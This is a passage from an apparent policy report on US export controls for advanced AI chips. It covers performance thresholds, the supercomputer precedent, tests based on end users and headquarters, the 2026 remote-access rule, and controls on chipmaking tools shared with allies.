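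The limits were plainly set to fit existing products. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is less than half a per cent below the processing limit. The 25 per cent import tariff on such chips uses "similar, but not identical" parameters, according to the law firm Covington (2026), so an exporter has to check each product against both sets.

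*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how these changes affected the gap between the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States and the most powerful one China could buy. When the H20 was the best permitted chip, the gap in TPP was 23.6 times. Once sales of the H200 became possible, it fell to 3.54 times, the same gap the 2022 rule would have left, because the H800 had the same processing power as the H200. Measured by TPP per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16 to 2.57 times. These figures compare peak arithmetic performance and leave out memory.

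### Why one number is not enough

Most large AI systems write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, which limits how many tokens per second each can write for a single user. The H20 is therefore up to 19 per cent faster at this task, although the H100 has nearly seven times its TPP.

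The advantage of faster memory shrinks when a service handles many users at once. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters, it can use them for all of those users, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. Arithmetic is also the bottleneck while the model takes in a user's prompt, because it can process all the words together. A company that runs long conversations for a few users at a time could therefore rank the same two chips differently from one that summarises long documents.

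Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, explored a wide range of chip designs that the rules would still allow. The best were 4 per cent faster than a restricted chip at processing a prompt and 27 per cent faster at generating the answer. These designs existed only on paper, but the H20 was already a real chip produced by the same approach.

Training depends more on processing power and on the links between chips, which was the reason for the 2022 link test. But good engineering can partly make up for slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, reorganised the work among them to compensate for the slower links.

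Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In the earlier example of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, 30,000 H200s took a little over three months. About 200,000 H20s could do the same work in the same time if they ran at the same fraction of their peak speed. The H20s would draw about 80 megawatts at their rated power, compared with 21 for the H200s, and would need far more cabling and floor space. A limit on each chip's performance makes such a project more expensive but doesn't rule it out, and how much it deters buyers depends on how much money and electricity they have.

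Memory bandwidth is also an incomplete measure. The 2026 definition covers DRAM, but some chips keep a model in memory on the processor itself. The survey *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) describes a system that generated 2,700 tokens a second from an eight-billion-parameter model on a processor from the US company Cerebras. The processor is the size of a silicon wafer and has 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Its processing power would put it far over the TPP limit anyway, but a smaller chip built on the same principle could have modest DRAM bandwidth and still generate text very quickly.

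The definition also counts a chip's bandwidth to some memory reached over its external links as "interconnect bandwidth", which applicants must report but the rule does not cap. A designer could therefore move some memory traffic onto those links to stay below the 6,500 limit on memory bandwidth, though officials would see the link speed in the application and could refuse the application.

### The precedent of supercomputer controls

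The United States had tried to define powerful computers by a single number before. In the 1990s it rated them by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Limits introduced in 1996, which did not last, required a licence to export computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, in China and several dozen other countries.

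| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The government kept raising it because ordinary business computers kept overtaking it. In 1999 Apple advertised that its Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the export rules for supercomputers. Engineers had also learned to join cheap computers into clusters, so the limit on a single machine became a poorer and poorer measure of the computing power a buyer could assemble.

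In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the unit itself, carrying out a decision Wassenaar members had made the previous December. The new measure, "adjusted peak performance", counts only floating-point calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives more weight to processors designed for long rows of numbers. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion such calculations a second after weighting. The limit rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops at the start to 29 by October 2023, when it was about to become 70.

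The limit on adjusted peak performance is still in force for computers, alongside 3A090, and one company complained to BIS that it could not tell which limit applied to its exports to China. BIS replied that adjusted peak performance describes the combined power of many chips, while 3A090 applies to one chip at a time, and that a product can be subject to both.

The older measure, adjusted peak performance, would be a poor guide to AI chips because it is based on 64-bit calculations. AI rarely needs that precision, and Nvidia has devoted less and less of its processors to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025, the MI355X, was almost 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 on 64-bit numbers but only 12 per cent faster on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Officials who relied on adjusted peak performance would conclude that the B300 was weak. TPP avoids this problem by accepting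 any bit length, but it rests on the assumption that AI work will continue to consist mainly of multiply-accumulate steps.

The government raised its computer thresholds in the 1990s because many companies were selling machines above them, including machines for the home. By contrast, only a few factories can make chips like the H200, and when BIS revised its chip thresholds in 2023, they covered more chips than before. But a threshold on processing power can still become outdated quickly. Nvidia's best chips have doubled their 16-bit performance about every 17 months, close to the rate at which the government had to raise the MTOPS limit. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every three and a third years, so a limit on bandwidth should stay relevant for longer.

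### Is a fixed line worth keeping?

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that both buyer and seller can check it. A company can classify a product before it is built, and an outside laboratory can test whether a shipment matches its data sheet. A foreign government can do the same calculation without American intelligence. None of this is possible under a rule against chips "useful for advanced AI", and the April 2025 test for the H20, with its unspecified "combination", came close to such a rule. 3A090 largely meets Hirschhorn's requirement that a control give clear technical parameters.

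Only someone with a chip's performance data can check whether it meets a performance threshold. A factory that makes chips to a customer's design may not know how fast they will run, and the customer may have reason to mislead it. BIS therefore tells chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and was designed for data centres unless they can show otherwise. In the early 2025 version of the rule, one way to do so was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion. Transistor count is a rougher measure than performance, but a factory can estimate it from the area of the die and its own manufacturing process. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS limited the ways to overcome the presumption in November 2026 for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

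Critics also point out that a fixed limit soon goes out of date. The 4,800 limit was 96 per cent of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip in 2020, 30 per cent when the first rule took effect and less than 9 per cent by the time of the B300. A restriction on the very best chips thus came to cover several generations of them without anyone deciding that it should. BIS could revise the limit and announce the revisions in advance, as it has already done with transistor counts. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the 2025 rule raised the ceiling to 35 billion transistors for 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A schedule for TPP would be harder to get right, since few people in 2022 could have predicted how much 4-bit arithmetic would add to the B300's score.

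Critics object that companies redesign chips to stay within the limits, but this is partly evidence that the limits work. Nvidia had to give up 85 per cent of the H100's processing power to sell the H20. The redesigns became a problem because the rules left other aspects of performance unrestricted. They did not limit the H800's processing power once the links between chips were slow enough, and they did not limit the H20's memory bandwidth.

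More limits would close some of these gaps. Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding features of a chip's internal design to the existing measures. In their tests, the range of actual performance among chips with the same score was up to 42.4 times narrower with these combined measures than with theoretical processing power alone. They also suggest using such features to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips, which would be sounder than relying, as the rules do now, on how a company markets them. A gaming chip could be designed to be inherently poor at AI.

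Adding more measures makes the rules harder to follow. Companies had already complained in 2022 that only a small group of specialists could follow them, and that others would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but still simplified the calculation. A short list of limits on processing power, memory and links, which controls a chip if it exceeds any one of them, seems a better compromise than either a single figure or a full model of the chip. The limits would still need regular revision, and designers would still look for whatever the list left out.

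However, no list of chip features accounts for quantity. A buyer with enough permitted chips can exceed the computing power of a smaller number of forbidden ones, as the cluster builders of the 1990s did. BIS has also begun to consider total computing power, with a threshold of 12 million TPP for remote access to data centres. That equals about 758 H200s or 5,068 H20s, and an exporter has to know who is using the machines to apply the threshold.

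## Defining the restricted buyer, user and place

Performance limits in the US controls apply to every buyer alike, but the other limits depend on who will use a chip, where it will be located and what it will be used for. An exporter can't determine any of these from the chip's data sheet. Officials have tried tests based on military purpose, company headquarters, ownership and country. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 combines several of them.

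### Military purpose

BIS has had a special control on military end use in China since 2007, and widened it in 2020. "Military end use" now means building an item into a weapon or other military item, or anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of military items. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force, an intelligence agency or any organisation whose activities are meant to support military end uses. An exporter that knows of such a use or user needs a licence even for some fairly ordinary goods.

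This works well enough for a truck engine on its way to an army depot, but badly for a general-purpose AI model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on H200s and publishes the weights, and a military institute then adapts it to plan supply convoys. The chips arguably contributed to a military system, but the company never intended that and the chip seller could not have known. Something similar has happened with Llama, an American model published openly by Meta, which few people would call a military end user. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science had built a military intelligence tool on Llama.

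BIS has used military-civil fusion mainly as a reason for controls, but a 2021 defence law makes it a legal test. The law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies", including "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can qualify through affiliation with China's industry ministry, which regulates much of the technology sector and gives research grants and awards. Being listed affects Pentagon contracts but does not by itself trigger an export licence requirement.

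The evidence used to tie a company to China's military can be so weak that it would apply to almost any large Chinese technology company. The Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a military company in January 2021 under an older law, citing its investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A federal judge suspended the listing two months later, partly because 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics.

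Under the January 2026 relaxation, suppliers must distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, which is roughly what BIS said in 2022 they could not do reliably. The terms in the Federal Register require customer screening and compliance with the controls on military uses and users. If the 2022 argument holds, these assurances provide little protection. If they are good enough for an H200, the case for refusing the same buyer a Blackwell chip must depend on how much more the Blackwell can do.

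### Headquarters and ownership

Since October 2023 a company has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it, or its "ultimate parent company", has its headquarters in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. BIS added this test because a Chinese company could otherwise have bought the chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, shows why the test has two parts. Its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands, its head office is in Beijing, and TikTok has a headquarters in Singapore. A test based on legal registration would miss the whole group. A test based on headquarters would cover ByteDance but miss TikTok, unless it also considered where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

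The test works less well for a company that moves. The AI start-up Manus began in China and relocated its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If such a move is genuine, the company leaves the restricted group even though its founders and software are the same. A supplier has to judge from outside whether the move is genuine. The test also covers a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary that wants chips to simulate crash tests.

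Ownership is a more exact test. Until September 2025, a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was not automatically restricted, so a listed company could set up a new firm and keep buying through it. That month BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed companies, but it suspended the rule in November under a truce with China.

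The rule adds holdings together, so a firm is restricted if one Entity List company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. It also follows chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a firm that owns half of a second firm, both firms are restricted, although the listed company's economic share in the second is only a quarter. An exporter that knows of a listed shareholder but can't establish the percentage must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

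A company that is 49 per cent owned by a listed company is not covered, even if the listed company also picks its managers. This is a serious gap in China, where many internet groups run businesses through companies they control by contract but do not own. The same firm can therefore be covered under one of the two tests and not the other.

| Firm operating in Singapore | Restricted by headquarters? | Restricted by the 50 per cent rule? |
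|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a Shanghai company not on the Entity List | Yes | No |
| Wholly owned by a Shanghai company on the Entity List | Yes | Yes |
| Run by its Singaporean majority owner; one Entity List company holds 49 per cent | No | No, but a warning sign |
| Half owned by two Entity List companies together, half by its Singaporean managers | Doubtful: no single parent | Yes |
| Moved from Beijing by its founders, with no corporate owner | No, if the move is genuine | No |

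### Sorting countries into tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence by default for advanced chips worldwide, then exempted or rationed countries according to their tier. The 18 partners in the top tier included Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Each country in the large middle tier had an allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100-class chips. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 chips) did not count against the allocation.

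The location of a company's headquarters also determined which kind of advance authorisation it could get for data centres, according to a Hogan Lovells commentary on JD Supra. Companies headquartered in top-tier countries could get a "universal" authorisation and build in most of the world. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau and the D:5 countries, could get only a "national" one. Holders of the universal kind had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them.

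The scheme fitted the European Union badly because it put only ten of the 27 members in the top tier, although goods move between members without customs checks. A German company could have imported 100,000 chips freely, while a Polish one would have competed for its country's allocation.

According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allied governments. Commerce said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries it had put in the second tier. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had also written some earlier BIS guidance into law, and companies could not be sure which parts of that guidance still applied.

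The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement and restored the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It kept two parts of the rescinded rule, a licence exception for manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. National chip allocations no longer exist.

### Remote access as a controlled use

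Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent access to advanced chips that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a BIS opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. BIS held that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations. If a foreign customer ran software on someone else's server without downloading it, no export had taken place. A Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a single H200, but could rent ten thousand from a nearby data centre without one.

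The new rule narrows that position. It controls the movement of the chips and makes remote access one of the uses that trigger a licence requirement, although a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes it as treating remote access itself as an export. A cloud company that buys chips in Texas and keeps them there exports nothing, so this control, as worded, does not apply to the computing power it rents out from Texas.

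A supplier needs a licence if all of the following are true:

- It is exporting, re-exporting or transferring within a foreign country an AI chip or computer under 3A090 or 4A090, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control.
- It has "knowledge" that the item will go to a data centre, anywhere, that gives direct or indirect access to computing power to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
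- That access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across "linked data centers".
- The computing power is not for a commercial recommender system.

BIS will review applications case by case. Its policy on direct sales is stricter, since an application to sell a Blackwell chip in China still faces a presumption of denial.

In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which officials may infer if a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A distributor that sells 5,000 chips to a new Thai operator with no known customers can't protect itself by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. These checks cover more than the licence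 requirement, which depends on the location of headquarters. A supplier could find that Chinese investors hold 40 per cent of a customer and still have to work out whether the sale needs a licence.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Osaka serves only Japanese clients for two years and then takes on a large Chinese one, its operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. Building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the rule, which removes the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts whenever someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

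BIS counts sites as "linked data centers" if their connections let them work as one system, with computing jobs spread among them and the same data copied from one to another. This definition stops an operator from splitting one large cluster among several buildings to stay under the limit, but cloud companies also connect their sites for ordinary reasons. If Chinese customers use 100 H200s at each of an operator's 20 linked sites in Asia, their combined use is almost 32 million TPP, although their use at each site is less than a seventh of the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

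Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat probably concerns future exports because an operator that goes on renting out chips it already owns may be exporting nothing new, but will want more chips later. BIS may revise the rule after comments close on 19 January 2027, but operators have to prepare their applications under the present wording.

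The second main part of the rule concerns place. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers meet the reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover remote access. An American cloud company in Malaysia doesn't need a licence to receive chips for its local customers, but it does need one to serve a large Chinese client.

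### Counting to twelve million

Each H200 counts for 15,832 toward the limit of 12,000,000, so the 758th chip takes the total over. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, counts for 56,000, so the 215th does. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks are enough to cross the limit.

The limit is tighter still for Blackwell customers who need 8-bit numbers, because the B300's score is calculated from its 4-bit performance. At 8 bits, 214 B300s do over a third less arithmetic than 757 H200s.

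A developer just below the limit could not train on the largest scale, but with patience and efficiency it could still train a strong model. At the working rate assumed earlier for an H200, 757 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Strong models have needed far less computation. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, and 757 of them would complete that run in about five months.

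The limit does even less to restrict the running of models. A trillion-parameter model needs fifteen H200s per copy, so 757 chips can hold 50 copies. Those copies don't have to communicate, so a company could rent a block of chips from each of several unconnected providers and stay below the limit at every one. Training across the same sites would require linking them. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond in much this way, by training at home and running their models overseas.

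Aggregate TPP also measures capacity rather than use over time. A customer with 1,500 H200s for one week (252,000 chip-hours) therefore exceeds the limit, while one with 757 for a year (6.6 million chip-hours) does not.

### A video company and a Singapore subsidiary

ByteDance ranks videos with recommender systems and also trains the language models behind its Doubao chatbot. Suppose it rents 5,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of 79 million, from a Malaysian operator. It uses 4,300 to rank videos and 700 to train a language model. If exempt work doesn't count towards the limit, the remaining 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP and need no licence. If ByteDance then switches another 100 chips to the language model, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. The operator may not notice the change, because no hardware has moved and customers seldom let operators inspect what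 they are computing.

The boundary between the two kinds of work is also becoming less clear. In 2024 ByteDance researchers published HLLM, a recommender in which one language model reads descriptions of items and another predicts what a user will want next. Improving such a system can mean training a language model, so even an honest engineer might struggle to classify a particular job. A program that recommends shoes may pose little threat, but the BIS exemption is based on function, which an outsider can verify only with the customer's cooperation.

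The Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Shanghai company needs a licence to buy even one H200 for its own office, both because of its parent and because Singapore is on the new list. It can rent 700 H200s from a data centre in Japan without anyone needing a licence, but if it rents 800, the Japanese operator needs one. The rule narrows the old gap between buying and renting but still allows sizeable rentals below the threshold without a licence.

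Suppose the owners genuinely move the parent company to Singapore. The headquarters test no longer applies to the company in Japan or anywhere else. The country requirement still applies in Singapore, so BIS would at least see an application before any chips arrived there. The five-country list therefore makes up for some of the weakness of the headquarters test, but only in those five countries. It also creates paperwork for every Singaporean company with no Chinese connection.

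### The government's reasons and the objections

The government presents the remote-access control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to these companies, but they can train the same models by remotely using the same chips in a rented building abroad. BIS (2026) said in a press statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

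Commerce used its power under the 2018 Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such "interim final" rules for emergencies. It is hard to see an emergency here, because BIS had expressly allowed the practice since 2009. But a long public consultation would have given data centres time to stock up on chips for their Chinese customers.

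Lawyers have objected most to what the rule implies about past conduct. Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a good defence against any claim that they were already breaking the law. The firm also recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

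Before the government issued its rule, Nvidia reportedly told cloud customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of computing power. An operator with 10,000 H200s that drew 49 per cent of its revenue from Chinese clients might be giving them the use of about 4,900 chips, more than six times the new limit. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that, after the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

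SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first two weeks, and reported that banks had put related loans on hold. The figure does not separate delayed deals from cancelled ones, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once licences arrive. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had told partners to halt all AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, including those the rule would allow under licence.

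## Chipmaking tools, memory and the part played by allies

A limit on finished chips works only while the buyer can't make its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security has given this as a reason for controlling chipmaking tools alongside chips since October 2022. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H200's. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, and gets working processors from half the sites on each, would produce roughly 300,000 a month. That is more than the ceiling of 200,000 on all H200 exports to China and Macau in the earlier example of licensed sales. Each processor would also need six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for a total of 1.8 million stacks a month.

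The United States restricts both chipmaking tools and memory. But American companies make only some of these products, so the controls also depend on decisions by the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments.

### Who makes what

A factory builds a chip in layers. In lithography, a machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching tools cut the pattern into the material underneath, and deposition tools add thin films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM dies and joining them with thousands of vertical connections called through-silicon vias. In advanced packaging, a company then mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base of very fine wiring.

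| Step | Leading suppliers | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | United States, Japan, Netherlands |
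| Measurement and inspection | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | United States, Japan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |

If the United States restricts an etching tool and Japan doesn't, a Chinese factory can often buy a Japanese version instead. The American supplier then loses the sale, with little effect on the factory. In advanced lithography, the United States has no domestic supplier to restrict.

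### What counts as an advanced chip factory

BIS requires exporters to get a licence to send listed chipmaking tools anywhere in China. They also need one for almost anything under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, if they know it will go to a Chinese factory that makes any of the three kinds of chip classed as "advanced-node".

| Kind of chip | Definition in October 2022 | Definition since January 2025 |
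|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14-nanometre node or below, or non-planar transistors | Unchanged |
| NAND flash (storage) | 128 layers or more | Unchanged |
| DRAM (working memory) | Half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, or more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, objects that nobody in the industry considered 16/14 nanometres advanced even in 2022, when the leading companies were producing at 7 and 5. He is right about the market, but a factory with a working 14-nanometre line already has most of the tools and skills it needs for 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, so a limit set at 7 would come too late. He argues more convincingly that a fixed limit goes out of date, which is also true of the chip thresholds.

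BIS revised the DRAM limit twice in two months. In December 2024 it restated the old limit, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, as a cell area, which a laboratory can measure. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array, and in the usual layout a cell takes up six times its square. The limit therefore became 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. In January 2025 BIS raised it to 0.0026 square micrometres, equivalent to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometres, which brought more factories under control. According to *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a set of BIS slides by Monroy, Chamberlain and colleagues, the December figures matched the dies in HBM3 memory and the January ones those in the older HBM2. The count of vertical connections covers dies built for stacking even if their cells are larger.

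A different US rule still uses the old measure. It treats DRAM as older-generation if its half-pitch is above 18 nanometres, and logic chips as older-generation at 28 nanometres and above, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. DRAM at 20 nanometres, with a cell of about 0.0024 square micrometres, is therefore older-generation under that rule but advanced under the export rules. A 22-nanometre logic chip with flat transistors is neither older-generation under that rule nor advanced under the export rules.

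"Factory" is also hard to define, because a company may make 28-nanometre chips in one building and advanced ones next door, and a tool delivered to one can serve the other. BIS tells exporters to treat two connected buildings as a single facility unless it has advised them otherwise.

### The limit on memory and the presumption on foundries

Since the end of 2024, HBM sold separately has needed a licence for China if its "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes a second and an area of about 92 square millimetres has a density of 2.8, and an HBM3 stack has a density of about 7. The limit therefore covers every generation that an AI chip designer would want, although BIS lets some HBM2-class memory into China for certain uses.

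Under the controls, memory mounted beside a processor counts as part of the processor. Until April 2025, Nvidia could therefore ship the H20 to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM without a licence, but it would have needed one to sell the same memory stacks separately. This gave customers short of memory a reason to buy the H20 besides its computing power.

A Chinese designer can also try to get its chips made abroad, as Huawei did at TSMC through other firms. The presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a is aimed at this route. It applies to logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. Under the January 2025 version, as Monroy and colleagues set it out, a chip factory (a foundry, if it manufactures other companies' designs) could overcome the presumption in three ways:

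- a designer on BIS's approved or authorised lists supplies a data sheet showing that the chip falls below the limits;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests to its transistor count;
- a packaging company on BIS's approved list attests to the count.

In the last two, the attestation comes from a company that has handled the silicon, so they don't rely on the designer's word. They also gave an unlisted Chinese designer of phone processors a way to keep using TSMC, though BIS narrowed these options in November 2026.

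### What each ally restricts

| Government | Main limits that affect China |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | September 2023: immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, and some deposition tools. September 2024: overlay up to 2.40 nanometres. April 2025: some measurement and inspection tools |
| Japan | July 2023: 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and testing. 2024: certain electron microscopes and gate-all-around transistor technology |
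| South Korea | The multilateral lists, and a law on "national core technologies" that covers know-how for DRAM of the 30-nanometre class and below |
| Taiwan | December 2023: protected list of core technologies, including processes at 14 nanometres and below. June 2025: licences for supplies to Huawei and SMIC |

The Dutch and Japanese measures don't name China, but they require individual licences for exports there. South Korea's law mainly protects trade secrets, and the country had not adopted a package of tool controls like Japan's when BIS drew up its exemptions in December 2024. South Korea has particular reason to be cautious because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China and need American permission to equip them. BIS withdrew the two companies' open-ended authorisations at the end of 2025 and replaced them with yearly approvals.

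### The older immersion machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The disputes are about immersion machines, which use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A factory can use one to make a 28-nanometre chip for a car or, with more passes, a 7-nanometre AI processor. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and SMIC later did the same.

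Officials identify the machines by two figures. One is the smallest feature they can print:

Smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It is about 1.35 for an immersion machine and 0.93 for a dry one, which gives minimum resolvable feature sizes of 36 and 52 nanometres respectively. The 45-nanometre limit therefore separates the two types.

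The other figure is overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another. A single immersion exposure can't print lines much less than 76 nanometres apart, and a 7-nanometre chip needs them about 40 nanometres apart, so the factory has to print some of the lines first and then print the rest between them. If the gaps should be 20 nanometres wide, an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres changes them by 7.5 per cent and an error of 2.4 nanometres changes them by 12 per cent. A machine with a larger overlay error can still make the chip, but more of the output will be faulty.

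Washington and The Hague used the same measure but set different limits. The Dutch limit of 1.50 covered ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. In November 2023 BIS set its limit at 2.40, which added the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML built these in the Netherlands and could export them without a Dutch licence, so BIS claimed jurisdiction over them through their American parts. It waived the usual minimum share of American content for these models if they were going to an advanced-node factory and the exporting country didn't control them. A Chinese factory making 28-nanometre chips could still buy a 1980i without US approval, but one making 14-nanometre chips could not.

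In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the higher figure and took over the licensing of both models. This brought the Dutch list into line with the US one, but the Dutch government can still approve a sale that the US would refuse, such as one to a maker of older chips. The buyer may later use the machine to make denser chips.

### How US law reaches foreign tools

In December 2024 BIS added two versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. One covers the most sensitive tools going anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but only if they are going to factories that BIS has specially marked on the Entity List or to unmarked factories that make advanced-node logic or DRAM. A foreign tool can fall under either version just because it contains a chip from a factory that uses American equipment, as almost every modern tool does.

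BIS then exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. For a company exporting from its home country, the BIS slides give roughly this result:

| Tool shipped from | To a marked factory in China | To other buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands or Japan | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | US licence for the most sensitive tools and one further class | US licence for the most sensitive tools |
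| Taiwan | US licence for most chipmaking tools | US licence for the most sensitive tools |

Governments that run their own controls can qualify for the exemption, but Washington decides whether those controls are good enough. Allies object to that more than to any particular limit. A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by Stanciuc called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules.

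Allied companies also bear much of the cost. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 per cent. It also warns of Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, partly under American pressure, and China's response disrupted supplies as far away as Honda's factories in Mexico. CSIS adds that China's main memory makers use ASML machines, so cutting off tools or servicing could worsen a shortage that had already raised memory prices by about 90 per cent in early 2026.

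The United States responds that one supplier's sales can undo everyone else's restraint. That is true of lithography, where ASML has few or no rivals. But it is a less persuasive reason to override a government that already licenses the same machines, unless the United States really objects to that government's licensing decisions.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

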